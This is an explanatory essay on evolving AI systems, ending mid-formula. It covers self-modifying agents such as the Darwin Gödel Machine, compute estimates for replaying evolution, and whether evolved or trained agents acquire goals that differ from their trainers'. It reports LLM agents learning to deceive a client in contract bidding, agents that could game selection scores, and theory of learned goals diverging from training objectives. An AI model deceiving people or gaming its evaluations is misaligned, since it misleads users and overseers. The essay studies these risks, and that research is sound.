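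Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T′* > *T* such that E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T′*)] > E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*)]

Learnability: whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[*ℓ*(*t′*, *T*)] < E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*)]

Novelty means that if an observer stops learning at any point in the series, some later artifact will always be harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the series always makes later artifacts easier to predict.

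Hughes and colleagues use the example of a student who reads a research laboratory's papers. Suppose that each paper uses all the ideas in the earlier ones and adds one more, and that the student's error on a paper is the number of unfamiliar ideas in it. After the first *t* papers, the student's error on paper *T* is then *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) = *T* − *t*. After three papers, the student would find two new ideas in the fifth and seven in the tenth, so the series is novel. After eight papers, the student would find only two in the tenth, so the series is also learnable.

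A television showing random noise fails the novelty requirement because, once the observer has learned the noise's overall pattern, later noise is no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the observer may keep being surprised, but the series is not learnable because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. AdA counts as open-ended for about a month. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, counts as open-ended for human experts because it kept finding new strategies they could learn from. But a system could surprise people within a single game forever without becoming generally intelligent. Since the novelty condition refers to an endless future, no finite experiment can show that a system fully meets it.

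Hughes and colleagues conclude that a foundation model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, however broad its knowledge, because an observer who had learned the same data would eventually find nothing new in its output. They propose putting such models inside an evolutionary or other open-ended search, where tests against the world can supply new information.

### Language models as the source of variation

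A random change to a computer program usually breaks it, so Ray had to design a special machine language for Tierra. A language model trained on human code can instead propose the sort of change a programmer might try. *Evolution through Large Models*, by Lehman and colleagues, introduced this method, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places it at the start of a line of research that leads to today's self-modifying agents.

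Hughes and colleagues point out that a language model can also help with selection by judging which results are new or interesting. When the model both generates variations and helps select among them, human data influence both steps.

Searches that use language models can work with far fewer candidates. In a full POET run, the evolution strategy could try up to about 258 million variations of its walkers (512 for each of 20 walkers, 25,200 times). The language-model systems of Zhang and colleagues ran for between 50 and 200 iterations. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and the smaller figure excludes the computation used to train the language model.

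AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses this approach to improve programs. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores each new version. In the loop described in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and gives them to language models, which write modifications. It then compiles and scores the new programs, and adds only the best correct ones to the database. It may keep the population varied by dividing it into separate "islands" or by preserving the best program of each of several types.

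Researchers have used AlphaEvolve for data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it found some new mathematical constructions. The method doesn't seem to depend on one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a similar open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

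People still guide much of the search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), specialists who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. In Ecoffet and colleagues' terms, the specialists were bringing the search incentive closer to their ideal objective. AlphaEvolve is also far from evolving minds, because it evolves a population of solutions to one problem at a time.

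### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves agents. It is named after Darwin and the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. A Gödel machine would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

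*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) begins with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that directs it. The code serves as the genome. In each iteration, the system selects parents from an archive, and each parent writes a modified version of its own code. A new agent enters the archive only if it compiles and can still edit code, since otherwise it could have no offspring. Soros and Stanley's conditions for open-ended evolution include a similar test before reproduction. The archive also keeps agents that are not the best so far, in case they lead to better ones later.

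The fitness score comes from programming tasks. Polyglot is a benchmark in which agents modify existing code. On the Polyglot tasks used for selection, the share solved rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, most of which the agents had not encountered, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about two-thirds as large.

People set fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and wrote the procedure that uses an agent's failures to select what it should improve. That procedure suits programming, where an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at rewriting itself, which would not be true of an agent that got better at writing poetry.

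Zhang and colleagues therefore made the improvement procedure part of the genome. Each hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both. On Polyglot, the hyperagents' scores rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the selection tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, about as much as the original system's had.

The researchers also tried two tasks outside programming. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs on test tasks that the agents had not seen.

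| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting scores of zero for paper decisions make the progress look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't answer in the required format, while tossing a coin would get about half the decisions right. A fairer comparison is with an existing hand-built reviewer, which scored 0.630. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant on either task, but it needed no manual adaptation and clearly beat the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive.

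Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the ability to improve carried over to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the meta agents of hyperagents evolved in the earlier runs and let them produce new task agents for 50 iterations. The best of these scored 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the starting meta agent. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. The evolved meta agents had acquired generally useful practices, such as recording scores and noting which changes had worked.

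This head start mattered less in longer runs. After 200 iterations with self-modification switched on, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. They kept the test tasks hidden from the agents, but acknowledge that agents could still game the scores used for selection.

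Other successors change how the search chooses parents or shares discoveries. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates agents by their clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. This is closer to biological fitness than a score for the agent alone. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists Group-Evolving Agents (2026) as a successor.

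### An evolutionary route, or evolution as a tool?

Evolution does contribute something in these systems. Without an archive, each hyperagent replaced its parent, and the median run made little or no progress. The language model's ability to rewrite code was evidently not enough by itself. The evidence is thin, however, because each version was run only five times, and the range of uncertainty for paper decisions without an archive was 0.0 to 0.560.

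But the search starts with a language model that can already write programs, read research papers and follow instructions. Its weights stay frozen and evolution changes only the code around it, so most of the agents' general ability comes from human data. This is artificial selection, because people choose the tasks, the scores and, in the main experiments, the rule for selecting parents.

That doesn't disqualify them by Clune's standards, because he never required the search to be evolutionary, and in 2019 he suggested giving the environment generator access to the internet. Hyperagents learn part of their own improvement procedure, and OMNI-EPIC generates environments, so both carry out parts of his programme. But none of the systems described here learns its architecture, learning algorithm and environments all at once.

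AlphaEvolve and hyperagents give much weaker support to the idea that evolution could produce a general intelligence from simple beginnings. They deal with a much wider range of problems than POET because they start from models trained on human data. POET is better evidence for the idea, since its walkers started with random weights and learned from no human examples, but they learned only to cross obstacle courses.

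Hughes and colleagues think the combination is the most promising path anyway. They argued in 2024 that larger models and more passively collected data would soon stop being enough, and that a system would have to run experiments and learn from the results to go beyond what people already know. If they are right, evolution could become essential to further progress even though it did not produce the intelligence it started from. Zhang and colleagues would eventually like hyperagents to change how the search selects and evaluates them, and report preliminary experiments in which hyperagents modified how parents are selected. In the main experiments, the researchers keep selection and evaluation fixed, partly for safety.

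## Whether evolution's success can be repeated with the computing there is

Clune's existence proof, that evolution on Earth produced a general intelligence, is still the best reason to think that simple replicators could lead to one. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec had already argued from this history that people could build human-level AI before long.

### The argument in premises

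Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out a version that relies on running evolution itself:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution to produce.
3. Computers will before long be fast enough to match the amount of searching that evolution did.
4. Therefore, evolutionary algorithms will before long be able to produce human-level intelligence.

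The first premise is well established. The second doesn't account for the possibility that Earth was extraordinarily lucky, and the third depends on a calculation that nobody can do precisely. The argument also requires a simulated world to be able to reproduce whatever made intelligence useful on Earth. Tierra and Avida show that computers can host natural selection, but not that they can reproduce those conditions.

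Shulman and Bostrom also describe a looser version of the argument, in which evolution's success suggests that the problem is not too difficult for clever engineers, whatever method they use. This version doesn't require an estimate of the computing needed to repeat evolution, but it does need a separate premise about how good engineers are, which evolutionary history can't supply. Someone with enough faith in engineers wouldn't need evolution as evidence.

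### How much computation evolution did

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt at this calculation. It uses several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would greatly speed up economic growth. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, describes Cotra as treating the brain as a "proof of concept", on the reasoning that whatever computation "trained" the brain must be enough to train a general intelligence.

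Her largest anchor, the evolution anchor, covers the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. The unit is one arithmetic operation on a pair of decimal numbers. She reasoned as follows:

- About 10²¹ animals are alive at any one time, and the typical one is about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm.
- A nematode's nervous system does the equivalent of about 10,000 operations a second. (One well-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons.)
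- All nervous systems together therefore do about 10²⁵ operations a second.
- Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounded to 10¹⁶.
- The total is 10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

Over roughly a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, the total would be 3 × 10⁴¹ operations. Worms account for most of it because they have been numerous throughout that time. Seven billion human brains, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would perform nearly as many operations a second as the worms, but there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of the period.

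Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a neuron takes about one operation a second in models that lump many neurons together, over a million in a realistic model of its electrical behaviour, and about ten billion in the most detailed kind. They concluded that a computer would have to do between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year.

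The lower figure seems to be a slip. Their inputs (10²⁵ neurons, one operation a second each, a billion times faster than real life) give 10³⁴ operations a second. Over a year, that comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, the same as Cotra's method gives for a billion years. The agreement holds only for the crudest models of a neuron. If evolution depended on neurons' electrical details, the total would be about a million times larger.

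### The gap between that and existing computers

The largest training run with a published estimate is still that of Grok 4, a 2025 language model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI. By Cotra's estimate, the world's nervous systems perform that many operations in 50 seconds, and their total over a billion years is 600 trillion times larger than the Grok 4 run.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the gap would close in about 21 years, since 5²¹ is roughly 500 trillion. Other trends on the same page imply much longer waits.

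| What grows, and how fast | Years to get from 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10⁴¹ |
|---|---|
| Frontier training runs, 5 times a year | 21 |
| The same, at the ends of Epoch AI's 90% range (4 and 6 times a year) | 25 and 19 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, 2.5 times a year | 37 |
| Chip performance per dollar, 1.49 times a year, on a fixed budget | 85 |

Starting from the largest models of 2026 would shorten the 21 years by only about seven months. This relies on a commentator's guess, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, that those models took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

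The fivefold trend can't last anywhere near 21 years. Longer training runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. The leading laboratories have also been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. They probably still used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but they can outgrow the supply of chips only until they are using most of it.

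Money is the more obvious obstacle. Training costs have been rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, a run that costs a million dollars today would cost about 270 quadrillion dollars in 21 years, well over a thousand times the world's annual output. Frontier runs already cost far more than a million. The 21 years therefore show the size of the gap and shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

### Why the estimate may be too high

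Natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence, and much of what it did is irrelevant to that goal. Shulman and Bostrom give many examples. Evolution had to develop the chemistry of cells, which a computer with a power supply doesn't need. A great deal of selection went into contests between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a very dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn.

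Cotra adds that population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, so they were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Luck also made natural fitness a noisy measure of the relevant abilities, which an experimenter could test more cleanly.

Nobody knows how much computing all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If computing grows fivefold a year, each order of magnitude saved shortens the wait by about 1.4 years, so saving ten would cut it from 21 years to about seven. Saving 25 would reduce Cotra's total to around 10¹⁶ operations, which the fastest supercomputer of 2011 could do in a few seconds. Savings on that scale are credible only if the starting figure is much higher than hers.

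Some of these savings also assume that an experimenter can recognise progress towards intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a smooth series of increasingly difficult tests, and POET's generated obstacle courses are a small working example. But Clune's point about giving IQ tests to bacteria applies here too, because nobody has a useful way to score the first few hundred million years' worth of progress.

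Cotra's strongest evidence that evolution was wasteful comes from existing AI. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10²³ operations to train, fewer than evolution used in a second. If training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first tiny, jellyfish-like animals with neurons. This is good evidence that modern training methods are more efficient than natural selection at producing skills with a clear score. It doesn't show whether an evolutionary algorithm would also be more efficient, or whether the same gain applies to general intelligence.

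For the same reason, her probabilities are easy to misread. She thought it about 90% likely that the methods of 2020 could produce a transformative model with about as much computation as evolution used, or less, but that figure covers any training method, including gradient descent. She gave only about a 10% chance that the evolution anchor is the best guide to the minimum computation required.

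### Why it may be too low

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objects that Cotra counted the computation done by nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Storing text or running an Atari game takes very little computing compared with the model that learns from it, but simulating an environment in which intelligence could evolve might take a great deal.

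The computing required depends on how much of the world an experimenter has to simulate. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists two estimates for the whole Earth: 10⁴⁵ operations, based on thermodynamics, and 10⁶⁰, for a simulation at the level of molecules. The second would make the project permanently infeasible. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that evolving intelligence requires such a detailed simulation, and think that an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning might well work better than a copy of nature. In a discussion of Sempere's objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter similarly suggests that agents might play fairly simple games for an enormously long time.

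Even simple games may take too much computing, though. Cotra's figures allow 10,000 operations a second for each animal's nervous system, which is enough for one operation a second on each pixel of a 100-by-100 image. Almost any simulated body and surroundings would need more than that. The environment would probably take most of the computing for creatures with brains as small as a worm's, while the brain probably would for creatures with brains like ours, at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

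Her estimate also leaves out everything that evolved before neurons, and she acknowledges that for the simplest animals, simulating the workings of their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Finally, the estimate doesn't account for luck. If most planets like Earth never produce intelligence, an experimenter would have to simulate many Earths to get one success.

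### Finding ourselves on a planet where it worked

Evolution produced intelligence on the only planet we have examined closely, but that doesn't rule out very low odds, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet where it failed. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Every civilisation that evolved would still find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, in which the process that produced the observers also limits what they can observe.

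Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of these rooms and learn that its number is 10 or lower.

Under the **self-sampling assumption**, you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers. You had a 100% chance of a low number under heads and a 1% chance under tails, so getting a low number makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the **self-indication assumption**, you also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. The low number then cancels that advantage, leaving even odds.

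Self-indication, applied to planets, overwhelmingly supports the premise that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, because there would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us if intelligence were common. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a follower of this rule should risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting on that premise, even if all the other evidence went against it by a trillion trillion to one. Biological evidence has almost no effect on the conclusion. The rule would also make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if we gave that idea any chance at all to begin with. These are good reasons not to rest the case for evolving AI on self-indication.

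Under self-sampling alone, the fact that we evolved is no evidence of whether planets where intelligence evolves are common or rare, because every evolved observer comes from such a planet. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for facts about evolution that we could easily have found to be different.

### Other clever animals

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability independently, can help show how hard the abilities behind intelligence were to evolve. The selection effect guarantees that the ancestors of any observers acquired whatever intelligence requires, but not that the same abilities evolved in other lineages. If they did, they were probably not very hard to evolve.

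Evolution evidently got from worms to complex learning several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are another example.

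This leaves important gaps. Octopus brains may work in a way that does not extend to human-level thought, much as a chess program can beat any person at chess without being a step towards general intelligence. All these animals also inherited neurons from a shared ancestor. Shulman lists three possibilities in a set of slides: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from that ancestor, the step from a crow or chimpanzee to a human was hard, or selection effects gave us a common ancestor whose brain was unusually easy to extend.

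No other surviving species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the last step was hard. The first species to get there may prevent others from following, as humans may have done by occupying the niche and driving other species to extinction.

### What the timing suggests

Intelligence appeared on Earth about 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, and the Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in another billion or so. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing suggests intelligence is rare. Nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution to the lifetime of the Sun, so intelligence would normally take either far less time than a planet has or far more. If it took far less, most civilisations would arise on planets younger than ours. It therefore probably takes far more, and Earth is one of the few planets where it appeared in time.

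The same timing limits how many lucky breaks there were. A "hard step" is one that would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. If intelligence needed *n* such steps in sequence, then among the planets where all of them happened in time, the share where they were complete by time *t* of a habitable period *T* is

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

Earth was about 80% of the way through its habitable period when intelligence evolved. If that took seven hard steps, 0.8⁷ or about 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as ours, the figure the economist Robin Hanson obtained. With 20 steps it would be about 1%, and with 100 steps about two in ten billion. If this simple model is roughly right, evolution can't have depended on a long series of very unlikely steps.

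But the evolution of intelligence could have depended on a few hard steps, and we can't infer from the timing how improbable each one was. Hanson compares hard steps to locks that somebody has to pick by trial and error within an hour. Even if one lock would take a million years on average, anyone who succeeds will have opened it in a fraction of an hour, because otherwise they would have run out of time.

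How difficult it would be to repeat evolution's success depends on where the hard steps were. If they were in the origin of life or of complex cells, a programmer can avoid them by starting with simulated neurons. The model implies that probably no more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees diverged. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence may still be exceedingly hard to evolve, but that the evidence rules out many of the ways this could be true.

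### Running evolution again

A more direct test would be to repeat evolution. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that the history of life, replayed from an early point, would take a different course and almost certainly not lead to humans.

Biologists can rerun evolution on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor. All twelve evolved to grow faster in their flasks, but only one, after more than 30,000 generations, evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen was present. Zachary Blount and colleagues later restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population. The ability reappeared only in bacteria from later samples, which suggests that it depended on an earlier mutation with no obvious connection to citrate.

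Blount, Lenski and Losos reviewed such experiments and comparisons between species in *Contingency and Determinism in Evolution* (2018). They found that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among closely related lineages, but that outcomes differ more as lineages accumulate separate histories. The review therefore gives little assurance that a very long search starting from very simple agents would end up where evolution on Earth did.

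Evolving AI is an easier task than Gould's replay, because any general intelligence would do, however little it resembled us. Researchers can also try more than once. If one run in a thousand succeeds, the expected amount of computing needed rises by three orders of magnitude, or about four years of fivefold annual growth. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* reports an estimate by the researcher Ege Erdil that selection effects could add as many as six orders of magnitude, which would correspond to one success in a million attempts. A success rate of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would require more computing than any computer could provide. Experiments on bacteria in flasks can't show which of these rates is closest to the truth for intelligence.

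### What models trained on human data change

The existence-proof argument was once important for persuading sceptics that machine intelligence was feasible at all. Much of the evidence for that now comes from language models. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models do not yet match people at everything. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that six models had been tested on the institute's own work tasks and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. Even so, language models can write software and discuss philosophy after a training run equivalent to less than a minute of evolution.

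Cotra's estimates also make evolution from scratch look like an inefficient use of computing. She gave a combined probability of about 80% to routes that need less computation than the evolution anchor. Most of that went to estimates based on how much data a neural network the size of a brain might need, with typical values from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. The lowest of these is one ten-billionth of the 10⁴¹ operations estimated for evolution.

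Language models don't show that evolution from scratch now takes less computation. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* compares two of Cotra's anchors. The evolution anchor places most of the work of producing intelligence in finding a brain's initial structure and its way of learning, while the lifetime anchor places it in the learning itself. Language models also draw on human writing, and the 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 don't include the computation behind that writing, in human brains and in the evolution that produced them.

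The supply of training text may be running short. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* predicts that the largest models of 2028 will have about 4.5 times less data than they could use. If so, developers will have more reason to put trained models inside an evolutionary search, as Hughes and colleagues proposed. The computing needed for such a search would depend little on how many worms have ever lived.

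## What evolved agents come to want

Natural selection acts on what agents do, whatever their reasons for doing it. One animal might run from predators because it fears them, another because it dislikes their smell. If both escape equally often, they leave equally many offspring, and selection favours neither motive. Evolved agents therefore tend to want things that were associated with survival in the world where they evolved. These drives are proxies for survival and reproduction, and when the world changes, following them can stop helping an agent survive or reproduce.

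A stand-in for reproductive success is also more practical to pursue than reproductive success itself. An animal can't count its eventual descendants in time to learn from the result, but it can feel pain at once. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a baby that stubs its toe. If the baby cared only about passing on its genes, it would have to work out how a damaged toe might affect its chances of having children decades later.

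### Hunger, sex and unpriced traits

For most of human history, sugar and fat were hard to get, so a strong taste for them helped people through lean periods. The taste persists where both are cheap and plentiful, and people there often eat more than is good for them. People buy artificial sweeteners because they taste sweet but supply almost no energy, which shows that the drive is aimed at the taste rather than the energy.

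Sexual desire worked similarly. Together with affection for infants, it produced enough surviving children without anyone having to want descendants, or even to know that sex causes pregnancy. Contraception now lets people satisfy the desire without conceiving, and in most rich countries women have fewer than two children on average.

Selection still acts on humans. If a wish for large families is partly heritable, it should spread, but the contraceptive pill has existed for only two or three generations. Software agents might go through that many generations in a minute, so if they kept evolving, their drives could adapt to a changed world much faster. Their drives would then match the search incentive more closely, but might be no closer to what the experimenter wants.

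Selection can also change behaviour that nobody rewards or penalises. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 language-model agents that answered hard multiplication and subtraction problems. The agents shared one model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task, which served as the genome. In one market, every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong, and each token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt took its place.

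Over 25 rounds, the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because the model calculates better when it writes out its working. An agent that uses 309 tokens loses 209 units a round and exhausts its starting balance of 1,000 in the fifth round, while one that uses 160 lasts until the 17th. Some evolved prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In control populations, where agents were copied at random, accuracy drifted upwards, so the rewording of prompts alone doesn't explain the fall.

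The agents never learned how the market paid them and got no feedback, so none could have been deliberately saving money. An observer who saw only their cheap, useless answers might well have called them selfish. Harmful behaviour in an evolved population is therefore poor evidence that any agent has a harmful drive.

### Two readings of the human case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, treats human evolution as a warning. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he points out that evolution selected only for inclusive genetic fitness, the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, including through relatives it helps. Yet it produced humans, who for most of their history had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness. He infers that training an AI on an exact objective does not make the AI pursue that objective. Hubinger and colleagues develop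 the same worry. Training might produce a network with a goal of its own, and if that goal merely coincided with the trainer's during training, the network would score as well as one that shared the trainer's goal.

Intelligence widens this kind of gap, because a more capable agent can find more ways to satisfy a drive without producing the result the drive evolved for. Other animals also have sexual desires, but only humans were clever enough to invent contraception.

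Ecoffet and colleagues are more hopeful, because they credit the same gap with much of what people value. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, but people then used it to question their own desires and build institutions with other aims. Ecoffet and colleagues contrast this with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that turns the planet into paperclips even though it understands how trivial its goal is. The example assumes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept that such a machine seems possible, but suggest that in open-ended search it may be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentive that produced them.

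Both readings start from the same fact, but the hopeful one depends on who is judging. People approve of love and justice when they judge by the drives they ended up with. An experimenter who evolves agents is in evolution's position, so agents that outgrow the search incentive may be delighted with new aims that horrify the experimenter.

### Whether evolution is a fair model of training

The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison between evolution and training in several essays, including *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). A genome sets up a brain's early wiring and its reward signals, but most of what a person knows and wants comes from a lifetime of learning. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that hold a network's knowledge, so Pope thinks training resembles one person's lifetime much more than the evolution of a species. On this view,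 modern people are new training runs with different experiences, rather than agents trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. Those who like ice cream do so because they ate it and found it rewarding. Ackley and Littman's simulated agents likewise learned how to act from inherited ratings.

Jacob Cannell raises a different objection in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), arguing that humans are a great success by evolution's own measure because there are about eight billion of them. Nate Soares had already answered this kind of argument in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). People who really wanted to spread their genes would be eager to donate to sperm and egg banks, and few are. The size of the population shows that the stand-ins worked well for a long time, which Yudkowsky doesn't dispute.

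Pope's objection is harder to answer, but even if we compare training with a human lifetime, people's learned aims still differ from their reward signals. Heroin strongly activates the brain's reward system, yet most people avoid it because they can foresee what it would do to the rest of their lives. How worrying this is for AI depends on what training can control. Developers choose the data and can test a model repeatedly as it learns, whereas evolution provided no such supervision of what children learned.

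Pope is right that the human case is weak evidence about gradient descent. It proves that a mismatch is possible, but one example from a different process can't show how likely it is. His objection applies much less to agents that evolve, because selection among genomes produces them, as it did humans. Hybrids such as hyperagents fall in between, because whatever drives they have probably come mostly from the language model inside them.

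### Worlds of violent competition

Clune worries that researchers might try to speed up an AI-generating algorithm by copying nature "red in tooth and claw". Violence, hatred, jealousy and deception could then evolve because they helped agents survive. Researchers might also create these conditions without noticing what the incentives encouraged. If violent competition is the faster route to general AI, or if people believe it is, some organisations will have a reason to take it despite the danger.

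Nobody has tested whether violence speeds up the evolution of intelligence. We can't tell from life on Earth, because competition and cooperation evolved together here. POET's walkers became more capable without harming one another, but their world was very simple.

Deception can help an agent win without violence. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents bid for contracts. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, and another model, playing the client, chose the winner based only on the bidders' statements. After a session, an agent could reflect on it and rewrite its own instructions. When deception was allowed, one revision raised the Qwen model's share of wins from 12% to 56%, and its bids became more deceptive.

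Ying and colleagues' bidding experiment shows most clearly that lying is profitable when the client can't check what bidders say. It doesn't establish their conclusion that deception emerged as an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rivals cannot displace once it is common. Each agent revised its instructions once, and no population of agents competed to survive. In single-round bidding without any revision, the models had already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, even when nobody had told them that deception was allowed.

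### How cooperation evolves

Selection can also favour helping. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives will spread:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up and *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose a warning call leaves the caller with one fewer offspring and the listener with three more. For a sibling, *rb* is 1.5, so the gene for calling spreads. For a cousin it is 0.375, so the gene declines.

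An exact copy has an *r* of 1 in a mixed population, so selection favours helping it whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Programs copy themselves exactly most of the time, so cooperation between copies could be both very strong and very exclusive. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (2011), Clune and colleagues used digital evolution to compare several ways of deciding whom to help. Selection always favoured the method that most accurately identified carriers of the same altruistic gene.

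Unrelated agents can cooperate if they meet repeatedly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the player it exploits gets 0. In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Over ten rounds, a player can use tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move:

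- Two players using tit for tat get 30 points each.
- A constant defector gets 14 against tit for tat, which gets 9.
- Two constant defectors get 10 each.

If a share *p* of the population plays tit for tat and the rest always defect, tit for tat does better on average when 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which is true when *p* exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. A small cluster of cooperators can therefore take over. But the strategy is fragile, because after one accidental defection, two tit for tat players take turns punishing each other.

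Agents that never meet twice can still rely on reputation. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, describe a simple strategy of helping those who have helped others. It is stable against free riders if

*qb* > *c*

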